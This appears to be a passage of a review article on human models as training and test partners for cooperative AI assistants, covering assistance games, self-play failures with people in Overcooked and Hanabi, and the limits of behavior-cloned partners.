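# Models of human partners for training and evaluating AI assistants

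## What a human model is and why an assistant needs one

A human model is a computer program that stands in for a person while an AI assistant learns or researchers test it. Given a situation, the program assigns a probability to each thing the person might do next. Researchers build human models for robots, game-playing agents and chat assistants, where a second language model may write the user's messages. They use human models mostly because assistants usually learn to interact with people through reinforcement learning, a trial-and-error method that takes millions of interactions, more than any team could recruit people for. The assistant therefore learns to suit the human model, and how much it helps real people depends partly on how closely that model resembles them.

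### Policies, rewards and assistance games

A policy gives the probability of each available action in each situation. A human model and an assistant are both policies. In reinforcement learning, an agent tries actions and receives a reward after each step, which is a number that measures how well things are going. An algorithm shifts the agent's policy toward the actions that led to more total reward. Later rewards usually count less toward the total, because each step of delay multiplies a reward by a discount factor γ between 0 and 1.

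Helping someone adds a difficulty, because the helper may not know what the person wants. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, wrote this problem down as a game, which researchers now usually call an assistance game. A human and an assistant act in the same environment and receive the same reward. The reward depends on a parameter θ, which encodes the person's goal. At the start, chance draws θ from a distribution that both players know, but only the human sees the result. At every step both players observe the state of the environment, act, and see what the other did. Both want to maximize the joint return,

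J(human, assistant) = E[r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …],

where r₁, r₂ and so on are the shared rewards and E is the average over goals and over all the random choices along the way. J takes two policies as its inputs, so an assistant has no score until someone specifies the partner.

A toy example from the same paper shows how much the outcome depends on the partner. The human and the assistant make office supplies. A paperclip is worth θ to the human and a staple is worth 1 − θ, with θ between 0 and 1. The human goes first and can make two items. The assistant then makes either 90 of one item or 50 of each. Suppose θ is 0.52, a slight preference for paperclips. A human working as if alone makes two paperclips, worth 1.04, since one of each is worth only 1. An assistant that expects this behavior concludes that θ is above 0.5. If it considered all values equally likely beforehand, its average guess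 is now 0.75, so it makes 90 paperclips, worth 46.8, when 50 of each would have been worth 50.

The human can do better by giving up 0.04 and making one of each, which the assistant interprets as near-indifference. Making two paperclips leads to a total of 92θ and making one of each leads to 51, so a human who understands the assistant should make one of each whenever θ is between about 0.45 and 0.55. Making two paperclips then implies that θ is above about 0.55, not just above 0.5 as before. What an action reveals about a person's goals therefore depends on what they would have done with other goals. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) describes this dependence on the entire human policy as a distinctive feature of assistance games.

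### The human as part of the environment

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues looked for the best pair of human and assistant policies. But a designer controls only the assistant, so the more common approach is to fix the human policy and look for a best response to it, which is the assistant policy that earns the highest J with that partner.

Fixing the human policy simplifies the problem a great deal. Write T(s′ | s, h, a) for the probability that the environment moves from state s to state s′ when the human does h and the assistant does a. With the human policy known, one can average over the human's possible actions:

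P(s′ | s, a, θ) = Σₕ human(h | s, θ) × T(s′ | s, h, a).

The left-hand side no longer includes the human's action. From the assistant's perspective, it is the only decision-maker, the human is part of its environment, and the one thing it cannot see is the goal θ. A single-agent problem with a hidden part is called a partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP. *AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) credits the equivalence to a 2020 paper by Shah and colleagues. The equivalence is useful because researchers already have many algorithms for POMDPs, although large POMDPs remain hard to solve.

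The human policy also enters a second time, when the assistant works out the goal. After seeing the human do h, the assistant should revise its belief by Bayes' rule:

new belief in θ ∝ old belief in θ × human(h | s, θ).

A wrong human model can make an assistant mispredict what will happen next and misread the evidence about what the person wants. Its help can then be worse than none. In *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* (2019), simulated people chose repeatedly among options whose payoffs they were still learning. An assistant that assumed they were already choosing near-optimally sometimes left them worse off than they were without help.

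Some methods do not specify the human policy explicitly. *AvE* (2020) treats the person's behavior as part of the environment's unknown transition function and rewards the assistant for increasing the person's "empowerment", roughly the person's influence over what happens next. The method does not have to infer the person's goal.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues objected to a 2014 model of assistance because a person who is treated as part of the environment has no incentive to teach the assistant. A fixed human policy can react to what the assistant does within an episode, but it does not change when the assistant's policy changes. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026) instead pairs each assistant policy with the human's best response to it. This makes the mathematics tractable, but it relies on a very optimistic human model, in which the person finds the best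 response to any assistant.

### Why a partner's mistake hurts in a cooperative game

One could try to avoid modeling people by using self-play, in which an agent trains with copies of itself, so that one policy controls both players. *“Other-Play” for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2020) explains that self-play that converges finds a Nash equilibrium, where no player can do better by changing only their own strategy, and that in two-player games of pure competition it has produced superhuman programs for chess, Go and poker. These programs did not need a model of their human opponents.

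*On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (Carroll, Shah and colleagues, 2019) uses two small game trees to explain why this success does not carry over to cooperation. In both, the AI chooses left or right, then the human chooses left or right, and the game ends with a payoff.

In the competitive tree, the human wants the AI's payoff to be low. The AI plans for the worst, so it values each branch at the lower of its two outcomes. It goes right because that branch's value, 3, is higher than the left branch's. The human then makes a mistake and the AI receives 7.

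In the cooperative tree, both players want the payoff to be high. The AI now values each branch at the higher of its two outcomes, because it assumes the human will pick that one. The AI goes left because it expects a payoff of 8. The human then makes a mistake, and both receive 1, the worst outcome in the tree.

In a two-player zero-sum game, where one player's gain is the other's loss, an optimal strategy guarantees the AI at least a certain value against any opponent, so the opponent's mistakes can't leave it with less. In a cooperative game, the planned value is the most the team can get when both players choose optimally. If the human departs from the plan, the team gets that value or less, and nothing limits how much less.

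A human model changes the calculation in the second tree. If the human errs with probability p after the AI goes left, the left branch has an expected value of 8(1 − p) + 1p, or 8 − 7p. Suppose, for illustration, that the right branch paid a guaranteed 4. Going left is then better only if p is below 4/7. An AI that assumes p is zero will always go left, even when p is above 4/7.

Partners can fail even when neither makes a mistake. Bard, Foerster and colleagues (2019) point out in *The Hanabi Challenge* that equilibria in two-player zero-sum games are interchangeable, so each player can follow a different one without losing anything. This isn't guaranteed in cooperative games, where two skilled players with different habits can fail together. Carroll and colleagues give the example of agents that trained together on the card game Hanabi and came to use the hint "red" or "yellow" to mean that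 the newest card was playable, which no person would immediately understand.

Self-play therefore contains an implicit human model in which the partner behaves exactly like the agent. How bad this assumption is depends on the game. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that mixed teams of people and self-play-style agents did well in the video games Dota and Capture the Flag, though they suspect those teams succeeded because of the agents' individual skill. In the cooking game they built to make coordination matter, self-play agents did far worse with people than with copies of themselves.

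### Three test games

That cooking game is a simplified version of the video game *Overcooked*. Two cooks share a small grid kitchen. They put three onions in a pot, wait 20 time steps for the soup to cook, pour it into a dish and carry it to the serving area, which earns a shared reward of 20. Each cook has six actions: moving in one of four directions, staying put, and "interact", whose effect depends on what the cook is facing. An evaluation episode lasts 400 steps, so a score of 200 means ten soups. Carroll and colleagues designed five kitchens. In Cramped Room the cooks easily collide, and in Coordination Ring they have to get past each other on the way between two corners. In Asymmetric Advantages each cook has a different task that is quicker from their side. In Forced Coordination neither cook can serve a soup alone, and in Counter Circuit the efficient plan, passing onions across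 a counter, is easy to miss. Both players know the goal from the start, so Overcooked isolates the coordination half of the assistance problem. The environment is available as a public benchmark, *Overcooked-AI*, whose current version also allows soups with fewer than three ingredients.

Hanabi is a cooperative card game for two to five players. The deck has 50 cards in five colors, ranked 1 to 5, and the team tries to stack each color in ascending order, scoring a point per card up to a maximum of 25. Players see everyone's cards except their own. On each turn a player gives a hint, discards a card or plays one. A hint names a color or a rank and points out all the matching cards in one teammate's hand. Each hint uses one of eight information tokens, and discarding a card recovers one. Three wrong plays end the game with a score of zero. Bard and colleagues calculate that the team can give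 at most 29 hints in a game, too few to identify every card it needs to play, so players have to infer the intentions behind each other's choices. For instance, a hint about a single red card suggests that the card is playable, since a teammate would otherwise have little reason to mention it. Groups of players turn such inferences into conventions, and a newcomer who does not share them will misread the hints. Dizdarević, Hammond and colleagues (2025), in *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge*, cite a self-play method that averages 24.61 points, and note that agents of this kind often play poorly with unfamiliar teammates.

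The Minecraft building task, from Laidlaw and colleagues, is a full assistance game in which a human and an assistant build a house, but only the human sees the plan. Both can move, place blocks and break blocks in a grid of 11 × 10 × 10 locations, each holding one of ten block types (air counts as one). An action that brings the structure closer to the plan earns a shared reward of +1, and one that takes it further away earns −1. Episodes last up to 1,500 steps. The environment has over 20,000 possible actions, most of them invalid at any given moment, and about 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals, compared with fewer than 20 in earlier assistance games. The plans come from houses that people built in an earlier study, so they share patterns an assistant can learn. The assistant can help dig a foundation knowing very little about the particular house, but to add the final decorations it has to infer what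 the human wants.

### Where the human model is used

In these games a human model can serve as a training partner, a test partner, or a component of the assistant's own planning. Carroll and colleagues trained an assistant with a model of recorded players built into the environment, as in the equations above. They tested it with a second model, a human proxy, trained on a separate half of the recordings. The separation matters because reinforcement learning will exploit the quirks of a training partner, and those exploits would count as skill in a test with the same partner. They expected the two models to resemble each other more closely than either resembled a real person, so they also ran a study with 60 people. To guard against researchers tuning their agents to a public test partner, Dizdarević and colleagues keep their Hanabi proxies on a server and limit each registered entry to 1,000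 games.

A planner also needs a human model because, to compare possible actions, it has to simulate what the person will do after each one. Laidlaw and colleagues' assistant searches a tree of possible futures, and at each step a neural network supplies probabilities for the human's next action and for the contents of the goal. This network is a second human model, distinct from the training partner, and unlike that partner it does not see the goal. Because it learned to predict people from the training partner's behavior, it will tend to inherit that partner's errors.

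Researchers have four main ways of building human models. Behavior cloning uses supervised learning on recorded play to predict what a person did in each situation. Reward-based models start from the person's goal and assume that people choose better actions more often than worse ones. KL-regularized planners also optimize for the goal, but with a penalty for straying from a policy cloned from human data. Population methods train the assistant with many different artificial partners instead of a single accurate model, in the hope that real people will fall within the range of those partners.

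## Why assistants trained with copies of themselves failed with people

In their 2019 Overcooked study, Carroll and colleagues compared self-play with training that uses a human model. For each of five kitchens, they trained agents that differed mainly in their practice partner. They tested the agents with a human proxy, and then tested three of them with real people.

### The agents

Three of the agents learned with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm that changes a policy in small steps. The self-play agent trained with a copy of itself. Population-based training used a group of three agents, which trained in every pairing. After each round, a copy of the best agent, with slightly altered training settings, replaced the worst. The researchers thought agents from this group might work better with people because they had trained with more than one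 partner.

The third agent practiced with a human model cloned from recordings of people playing together. When an agent trained with a competent clone from the start, it tended to let the clone earn all the reward and never learned to cook well. Carroll and colleagues therefore started the agent's training with a copy of itself and gradually replaced the copy with the clone. They skipped this self-play stage in Forced Coordination, where neither cook can earn anything alone.

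A fourth agent planned instead of learning. At each step it computed a near-optimal joint plan for both cooks, carried out its own first move, checked what the partner had done, and planned again. It implicitly modeled the human as a partner who always follows the best joint plan. The search took so much computation that the researchers could run it in only two kitchens. They also tried the clone itself as an assistant.

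### Results with the human proxy

A score with the proxy is hard to interpret on its own, because a slow partner limits what any assistant can achieve. Carroll and colleagues therefore trained another PPO agent with the proxy itself, so that it practiced with exactly the partner it would meet in the test. They called its score the "gold standard". In the notation J(human, assistant), the self-play agent's loss when it moves from a copy to the proxy splits into two parts:

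J(copy, self-play) − J(proxy, self-play) = [J(copy, self-play) − J(proxy, gold)] + [J(proxy, gold) − J(proxy, self-play)].

The first bracket is roughly what the team loses by having a weaker partner, which no assistant can do much about. The second bracket is what the team loses because the assistant trained with the wrong partner.

Self-play and population-based agents scored very well when paired with themselves, but with the proxy they struggled to match even the clone used as an assistant, which scored far below the gold standard. An assistant trained with the clone beat both kinds of agent and came closer to the gold standard. It still fell short because the clone did not behave exactly like the proxy.

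The planner showed the same pattern. It outscored the learning agents when paired with itself but fell far below the gold standard when paired with the proxy. Giving the planner the proxy's exact policy removed most of this shortfall, but giving it the clone's policy did not, because the team got stuck in loops.

In one of the two starting positions in Asymmetric Advantages, however, a team with the proxy outscored a team of two AI agents. Carroll and colleagues took this as a sign that agents trained with reinforcement learning had not mastered the proxy's role there.

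### Results with people

For the user study, Carroll and colleagues recruited their 60 participants on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. Each person played all five kitchens with one type of agent: self-play, population-based or clone-trained. This "between-subjects" design prevents habits learned with one agent from affecting games with another, but differences in skill between the groups add noise.

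The researchers used an analysis of variance, which tests whether group averages differ by more than the variation within groups would explain, and found that the type of agent had a significant effect on reward (F(2,224) = 6.49, p < .01). The clone-trained assistant did better than the self-play agent (p = .01) and the population-based agent (p < .01). It scored higher than both in three kitchens and about the same as the better of the two in the others. In some cases, a person paired with the clone-trained assistant outscored two people playing together.

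The clone-trained assistant's advantage over self-play is less secure than it appears, because it depends on which games are counted. Many participants, who knew the agent was an AI, watched it or got in its way instead of trying to play well, perhaps to find out what would break it. After inspecting the data, Carroll and colleagues removed these games, along with some broken recordings. Removing the uncooperative games is easy to defend, but with them included, the lead over self-play just misses the usual threshold for significance (p = .06). The lead over the population-based agent remains significant (p < .01).

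The clone-trained assistant also had weaknesses. In Forced Coordination and Counter Circuit, the clone imitated people very poorly, so the assistant had trained with a misleading partner. In one position in Asymmetric Advantages, the assistant left most of the hard work to its partner.

### What went wrong in the kitchens

Carroll and colleagues watched the games and described several recurring problems, though they called these accounts speculative.

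Asymmetric Advantages has two pots. During training, the self-play agents came to use only the top one. This does no harm when both cooks do it, but people use both pots. When paired with a person, the agent would wait for them to deliver a soup from the top pot while they were filling the bottom one, so the team had only one working cook. The clone-trained assistant learned to use both pots.

Coordination Ring is a loop-shaped corridor. Two copies that go around it in the same direction never meet head-on, so self-play favors settling on one direction, and either works. The agents came to rely on clockwise movement for some parts of the task and counterclockwise movement for others. People moved both ways, and when a person came from the other side, the agent kept walking into them until they gave way. The clone-trained assistant was more flexible. When it carried onions, it tended to adapt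 to the person's route, although it took the shortest path to a finished soup even if someone was in the way.

The planner had trouble because it assumed that its partner would move optimally, while real players are much slower. Suppose the best joint plan has the partner leaving a narrow spot on the next step. If the partner hesitates, they are still there when the planner arrives. The planner then computes a new plan from the new positions, but it still assumes that the partner will move at once.

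In each case the agent was relying on a wrong prediction about its partner. Carroll and colleagues measured this by using each policy to predict what people did in the games with AI agents. The clone and the proxy predicted people fairly well, but the self-play and population-based policies did badly, often giving almost no probability to the action the person took. The researchers had to raise these probabilities to at least 0.001 to keep the calculation from overflowing, which made the two policies' predictions look better than they were.

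### How people made up for the agent

The clone-trained assistant's advantage was smaller with people than with the proxy. Carroll and colleagues guessed that this was because people adapt. In Cramped Room, for example, a self-play agent carrying a soup always went right and then down to the serving area, even when someone was standing in the top right corner and going down and then right would have worked just as well. The proxy never learned to avoid that corner, but people could recognize the pattern and keep clear. Such adaptation mostly helps agents with rigid habits. The clone-trained assistant gained less from it because people had less to adapt to, and it could not have learned to rely on this help because the clone does not adapt.

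There are at least two other possible reasons. Real people probably resembled the clone used in training less than the proxy did. The agents in the two experiments also differed slightly, because Carroll and colleagues found better training settings after the user study and updated the simulated results, but did not repeat the study with people.

In *CoGrid & the Multi-User Gymnasium*, McDonald and Gonzalez (2026) partly test how far people's adaptation can make up for an agent's self-play training. They had 23 people each play 20 episodes of Cramped Room with a self-play agent that never changed. The people changed their role over time, delivering a larger share of the soups, but the team's score did not rise significantly. It stayed well below the roughly 7.5 soups that the agent averaged with a copy of itself. Pairs of people, by contrast, improved steadily over the same number of episodes.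 McDonald and Gonzalez suspect that the agent did so much of the work that any learning by its partners hardly showed in the score. Their episode-by-episode averages could also miss adjustments that people made within the first few minutes. Still, adaptation in this kitchen did not come close to making up for the agent's training.

### A human-like partner or just more situations

Carroll and colleagues considered whether practicing with a clone helps only because it adds variety, regardless of whether the clone resembles a person, and thought this unlikely. A clone does behave more randomly than a trained agent, so an assistant that practices with it sees the kitchen in many more states. But population-based training should also make agents more robust, and agents trained that way failed in similar ways. A planner can compute a sensible move from any state, yet the planner that assumed an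 optimal partner still did badly with the proxy.

The first reason is weak, because three agents that train together may well settle on the same habits. The second is stronger, though it rests only on simulations in two kitchens. Carroll and colleagues conceded that reinforcement learning on a wide enough set of states might recover most of the lost performance.

*OvercookedV2* (Gessler, Ellis and colleagues, 2025) gives a simple example in which only the variety of training situations matters. Alice sees a cat or a dog and presses one of several buttons, which lights up a numbered bulb. Every button lights an odd-numbered bulb for one animal and an even-numbered bulb for the other, so she and Bob do not need to agree on anything. The researchers trained ten pairs in self-play and then swapped the partners. The new teams failed because each Bob had only learned about the bulbs that his own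 Alice lit. A Bob who trained with an Alice pressing buttons at random scored perfectly with everyone. A random Alice is a poor imitation of any sensible partner, so she helped only through the situations she created.

They then tested whether the same was true of the original Overcooked kitchens. They trained ten self-play agents per kitchen and measured how well each played with the other nine. Then they trained ten more with varied starting states. At intervals during training, they let the agents play in all pairings, saved every tenth state, and started further self-play from the saved states. Each agent still trained only with copies of itself. The average scores were as follows.

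| Kitchen | Self-play, usual starts | Cross-play, usual starts | Self-play, varied starts | Cross-play, varied starts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cramped Room | 259 | 257 | 259 | 255 |
| Asymmetric Advantages | 278 | 278 | 277 | 276 |
| Coordination Ring | 214 | 96 | 269 | 198 |
| Forced Coordination | 199 | 138 | 200 | 193 |
| Counter Circuit | 163 | 59 | 184 | 140 |

Gessler and colleagues conclude that the problem in Overcooked is mostly poor state coverage: training leaves out many of the situations an agent will meet with a new partner. The results support this well in Forced Coordination, where the gap between self-play and cross-play scores almost disappeared, and in Counter Circuit, where it fell from 104 points to 44. They support it less well in Coordination Ring, where cross-play scores doubled but self-play scores also rose, so the gap fell only from 118 points to 71.

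A likely reason is that a varied start changes only where an episode begins, and the partner is still a copy. If an episode opens with two cooks face to face in the ring, the agent learns to get past a cook that follows the same rule as it does, but gets no practice with one that follows a different rule.

The first two rows of the table are also weak evidence of how well agents work with people. Self-play agents in Cramped Room and Asymmetric Advantages had almost no trouble with one another, but these are two of the kitchens where Carroll and colleagues saw such agents clash with humans. Agents that all pick up the same habit will do well in cross-play whether or not people share it. Gessler and colleagues did not run a user study, so their results can show that state coverage explains most of the difficulty between AI agents, but not between agents and people.

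They tried out the agents that Carroll's team had put online, including the one trained with a clone. When a human player in Cramped Room left plates on several counters, the agents stopped making progress. Some stood in a corner, and some kept putting down an onion and picking it up again. The agents could perform every step needed to make another soup. This looks like a plain failure of state coverage, which training with a clone had not prevented.

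An earlier experiment suggests that covering more states in training and using a good human model help in different ways. *Evaluating the Robustness of Collaborative Agents* (Knott, Carroll and colleagues, 2021), which shares three authors with the 2019 paper, trained assistants with human models and started some training episodes from states that had come up in games between people. It then used tests with an obvious right answer, such as whether the assistant takes over when its partner stops moving. The varied starts raised scores on these tests. But the average reward with a separate set of human models stayed level for assistants trained with behavior-cloned models and fell for those trained with hand-built planning models. All these assistants trained with a human-like partner, so the experiment can't settle whether coverage could replace one. It does suggest that covering more states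 mainly helps in rare situations, which have little effect on average scores.

### Kitchens where coverage is not enough

Gessler and colleagues concluded that the original Overcooked was a poor test of coordination with strangers and built a new version, OvercookedV2. In it, each cook sees only the nearby part of the kitchen, and there are several possible recipes. In many layouts only one cook can see which recipe to make, so the other has to find out from their partner.

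Two copies can solve this with a private code, such as putting a certain ingredient on the middle counter to mean a certain recipe. A stranger will misread the code no matter how many kitchen states they have seen. In one of the new layouts, the cooks get no signal except whether a delivery was correct, so they have to work out a code as they play. Agents trained with varied starts averaged 161 points there when paired with themselves and −55 when paired with each other (cross-play), since wrong deliveries lose points. Varied starts helped a great deal in only one of the six new layouts, where they raised the cross-play score from 36 to 112. In that layout, a cook can reveal the recipe by starting to cook it.

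None of the methods that Gessler and colleagues tried did well in cross-play across the new layouts, but language models have since done much better. In *Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators*, Chirra, Nakahashi and colleagues (2026) asked several models to write a cook's policy as a computer program that would work with unknown partners. The models could improve their programs only by running them against copies. Programs from separate runs of the same model then played together, and the best of them beat every earlier method in all six layouts. In the layout with no signal except the delivery result, programs by Claude Fable 5.1 averaged 174 points in self-play and 172 in cross-play. Practicing with copies therefore does not by itself prevent an agent from working well with unfamiliar partners. Ordinary self-play gives an agent no reason to prefer conventions that a stranger could understand,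 whereas these models were told to write for strangers and could choose their strategies accordingly. The Overcooked tests did not involve people, so it is unclear whether people would find the programs equally easy to work with.

### Training in many kitchens

Carroll and colleagues had suggested another way to widen an agent's experience, by training one agent to work in any kitchen. They reasoned that this agent might have to learn more general ways of coordinating, perhaps the same ones people use. Jha, Carvalho and colleagues (2025) ran this experiment in *Cross-environment Cooperation Enables Zero-shot Multi-agent Coordination*.

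Their program can generate about 10¹⁷ solvable kitchens by moving the pots, onions, plates and serving areas and rotating the layout. The researchers trained a single agent with copies of itself for three billion steps across these kitchens, leaving out the five original ones. An agent trained in one kitchen can get by with a memorized routine, such as going to the third square from the left and interacting. That routine fails once the pot moves, so an agent trained in many kitchens has to learn something closer to the task itself. Agents trained in a single kitchen scored zero in 100 new kitchens.

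More surprisingly, varying the kitchen during training also helped agents work with new partners. When Jha and colleagues paired separately trained agents in the five original kitchens, those trained across many kitchens did better than those trained in the test kitchen itself.

Jha and colleagues then recruited 80 people, half to play in the Counter Circuit kitchen and half in Coordination Ring. Each person played with several agents in random order. The cross-environment agent had not trained in either kitchen, but it scored higher than an agent trained there by fictitious co-play. That method, which Strouse, McKee and colleagues (2021) introduced in *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data*, uses self-play agents of varying skill as practice partners. The cross-environment agent scored lower than an agent trained with E3T, a form of self-play that adds randomness to the partner's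 actions and trains the agent to predict them.

People nevertheless rated the cross-environment agent as the most adaptive and the least frustrating, and it collided with them less often than any other agent did. Jha and colleagues suggest that it learned a general habit of staying out of the way, which may lower the score when the person plays badly. The study is good evidence that an agent can become a much better partner without human data. However, it did not include an assistant trained with a human clone, so it cannot tell us whether human data would help further.

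### Which explanation fits which failure

The agent that ignored the second pot seems to have failed because its training covered too few situations. If it had often trained in kitchens where the bottom pot was nearly full, it would have learned from the shared reward to finish that soup, whoever had started it. Gessler and colleagues' method might still have missed this, because it collects states from games between self-play agents. If none of those agents uses the bottom pot, the collection won't include states where that pot is nearly full. Recordings of people, or a clone that imitates them, would supply such states.

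The planner needed an accurate human model. Its only serious error was its assumption about how the partner would move, and its performance recovered when Carroll and colleagues replaced that assumption with the proxy's actual policy. Limited coverage of states cannot explain the failure, because no state was unfamiliar to the planner.

Both problems contribute to the collisions in Coordination Ring. An agent that never came face to face with another cook in training may not have learned to back up, and more varied training can fix that. But which way to go around the ring is a convention, and training on more situations does not teach the agent which convention a partner will follow. *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (2023) found that conventions varied considerably among 25 people who played Overcooked with its agents.

 

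Agents trained separately in many kitchens do not all choose the same direction either. Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination*, trained a group of agents separately by the cross-environment method and compared their choices in Coordination Ring. Holding an onion in the bottom left corner, some agents went clockwise and others counterclockwise. The researchers then trained a new assistant across many kitchens with a varied group of such agents as partners, and had it predict what would happen next. In a study with 73 people, it scored higher than the cross-environment self-play agent and four other methods in both Coordination Ring and Counter Circuit. Some of the gain may come from the prediction task, since removing it lowered the assistant's scores with other AI agents. But none of its training partners imitated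 people, which suggests that an assistant can learn to handle an unknown convention by practicing with partners that follow different ones, even if those partners are trained without human data.

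## Human models copied from recorded play (behavior cloning)

Behavior cloning fits a policy to recorded human play, unlike methods that use no human data. It doesn't need a reward function or any theory of what people are trying to achieve. Cloned partners are still standard in Overcooked research. Zhang and colleagues, for example, tested their 2026 assistant with behavior-cloned proxies before testing it with people.

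### From recordings to a policy

For the 2019 Overcooked clones, Carroll and colleagues had pairs of people on Mechanical Turk play each kitchen. A game ran for about 1,200 time steps, three times the length of an evaluation episode. The researchers discarded games that ended early or scored less than roughly what one person could earn alone (220 points in Cramped Room, for instance). This left 12 games in Forced Coordination, 15 in Counter Circuit, 16 each in Cramped Room and Coordination Ring, and 17 in Asymmetric Advantages. Because the filter removed the weakest teams, the clones imitate people who could play reasonably well.

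Carroll and colleagues then divided the games at random into two groups, one for the training partner and one for the proxy. They split each game into two single-player sequences, which pair the situation at every step with one player's action, so a game of 1,200 steps gives 2,400 examples. Each kitchen produced about 36,000 examples, or roughly 18,000 per model.

The next step is to describe each situation in numbers. The reinforcement learning agents received the complete state of the kitchen as a stack of grids, but a network can't learn to interpret those grids from so few human examples, so the researchers designed 64 features by hand. Most give the position, relative to the player, of the other cook, the serving area, the dispensers, the closest onion, dish and soup, and the closest pot in each of five states from empty to ready. The rest give the player's own location, the direction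 they face and whether they are next to an empty counter. None of the features records what happened on earlier steps.

A small neural network with two hidden layers of 64 units turns these features into a probability for each of the six actions. Training adjusts the network to minimize the cross-entropy,

L = −(1/N) Σ log π(aₜ | sₜ),

where sₜ is a situation, aₜ is the action the person took in it, π is the clone's policy and N is the number of examples. A clone that always gave the person's action a probability of 1 would have a loss of 0. Giving all six actions equal probability leads to a loss of log 6, or about 1.79. Confident errors are expensive: an action that the clone considered a one-in-a-thousand event adds 6.9 to the sum.

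Carroll and colleagues fitted five clones and five proxies per kitchen and picked one of each by hand. They chose a proxy that scored slightly higher than the clone because they expected a real person would usually outplay their own imitation. When paired with copies of themselves, most models for the first three kitchens scored about as well as an average person, but the models for Forced Coordination and Counter Circuit scored much lower.

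The clones also got stuck. For example, two cooks might walk into each other over and over. A policy without memory is prone to this because its action probabilities depend only on the current situation, so they stay the same when an action changes nothing. A clone that gives "walk forward" a probability of 95% will walk into an obstacle for 20 steps on average before it tries anything else. The researchers added a rule that makes the clone take a random action once it has been in the same position for three steps. As far as they could tell, the rule had no other significant effect on its behavior.

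### How small errors add up

Supervised learning normally assumes that a model will be used on the same kind of examples it learned from. A clone breaks this assumption because its actions determine which situations it faces next. After one unusual action, it may be in a situation that no recorded player reached, where another error is more likely.

Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, showed that the resulting loss can grow with the square of the length of the task. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, state the result as

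C(clone) ≤ C(expert) + T²ε.

C is the total cost over T steps, each of which costs between 0 and 1. The error rate ε is how often the clone's action differs from the expert's in situations the expert encounters. On each step, the clone has a chance of about ε of making its first error, and that error can raise the cost of every remaining step, of which there are at most T.

With an error rate of 1%, a clone has about a 1.8% chance (0.99⁴⁰⁰) of getting through a 400-step Overcooked episode without an error. If each error spoiled only its own step, the clone would lose 4 steps on average. If it never recovered from its first error, it would lose about 303. The bound is 1,600 steps, more than the whole episode, so it guarantees nothing. To guarantee a loss of at most 40 steps, the error rate would have to be no higher than 1 in 4,000.

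A clone's errors do more harm when it cannot recover from them. In *Overcooked*, a cook who steps the wrong way can usually step back. Recovery was harder in *Super Mario Bros.*, where Ross and colleagues cloned a near-optimal planning program. The program always jumped well before it reached an obstacle, so the recordings never showed Mario standing right next to one. The clone sometimes ended up there and stayed stuck. More recordings of the program did not help because they left out the same situation.

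More recent theory is more favorable to cloning. In *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, Foster, Block and Misra (2024) analyzed how the loss depends on the number of recorded games, rather than on a given error rate. They found that the loss grows only in proportion to the length of the task if three conditions hold: the expert always does the same thing in the same situation, the network can represent the expert's policy exactly, and one policy covers all time steps. Their experiments with a simulated walking robot and an Atari game fit this result.

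People don't meet the first two conditions. They act differently in identical situations, and Foster and colleagues prove that quadratic growth is unavoidable in general for such experts. A network that sees 64 features and no history also can't represent everything a player responds to. In *Efficient Imitation Under Misspecification*, Espinosa-Dice, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) conclude that a learner that cannot copy the expert everywhere has to interact with the environment as well as learn from recordings.

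### When the assistant creates the new situations

When a clone serves as a training partner, the assistant is a second source of unfamiliar situations. The clone learned from recordings of two people playing together, but an assistant moves faster than a person and may leave objects where no person would.

Reinforcement learning makes this worse because it rewards the assistant for exploiting the human model's biases, as Yang, Carroll and Dragan point out in *Optimal Behavior Prior* (2022). Suppose that, because of a fitting error, the clone delivers soups unusually quickly when there are dishes on a certain counter. Training will then reinforce putting dishes there, even though no real person would react that way. The assistant therefore learns to trigger the errors that increase its reward, so the clone's errors don't simply average out over training.

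A planner that relies on a clone can fail even more visibly. Carroll and colleagues built one that searched for the best sequence of moves given what the clone would do at each step. Considering every action the clone might take would have required too much computation, so they made both the clone and the proxy always take their most likely action. When the planner used the clone as its model but played with the proxy, the pair often got stuck in a loop for the rest of the game and earned little or nothing.

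Like the planner that assumed an optimal partner, this planner never revises its model of its partner, however often the partner acts differently than the model predicts. If the planner waits for the proxy to step aside and the proxy's most likely action is to stay put, nothing changes and both cooks repeat their choices.

Carroll and colleagues attribute the loops to the lack of randomness. Their reinforcement learning experiments support this, since an assistant trained with the same kind of clone, but with its random choices left in, did well with the proxy. A wrong prediction does limited damage if a random move soon breaks the deadlock. Still, the clone and the proxy were trained on two halves of the same recordings, and the differences between them were enough to ruin the planner's performance.

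### What a clone leaves out

Even a clone that made no errors of this kind might not behave like any particular person. Suppose that half of all players always go clockwise around Coordination Ring and the other half always go counterclockwise. A clone fitted to all of them minimizes cross-entropy by giving each direction a probability of 50%. If it chooses a direction at five points in each game, it will make the same choice all five times in only one game out of 16, whereas real players always do. An assistant trained with this clone would learn to cope with a partner who changes direction at random, but training would not reward it for working out which direction a partner prefers.

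The actual Overcooked clone is less indecisive than this because its features include the direction the player is facing, which suggests where the player was going. But it has no other memory, so it cannot take into account that its partner has ignored the onion on the counter twice, or that it has itself been waiting for ten steps. A recurrent network can, because it carries information from one step to the next. It can also pick up an individual's style from the early part of a game, and Laidlaw and colleagues note that recurrent clones can implicitly represent a mixture of different people.

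People also learn while they play, and Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that their clone does not. A recurrent clone could imitate the learning in the recordings, but recordings of two people only show how people adapt to each other, and they may adapt differently to a machine. *NestRL* (2026) represents the person as someone who reasons about the agent and adjusts to it. It argues that giving the partner hidden traits is not enough, because the agent must also learn that the partner reacts to the agent's actions.

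### Collecting data in the situations that matter

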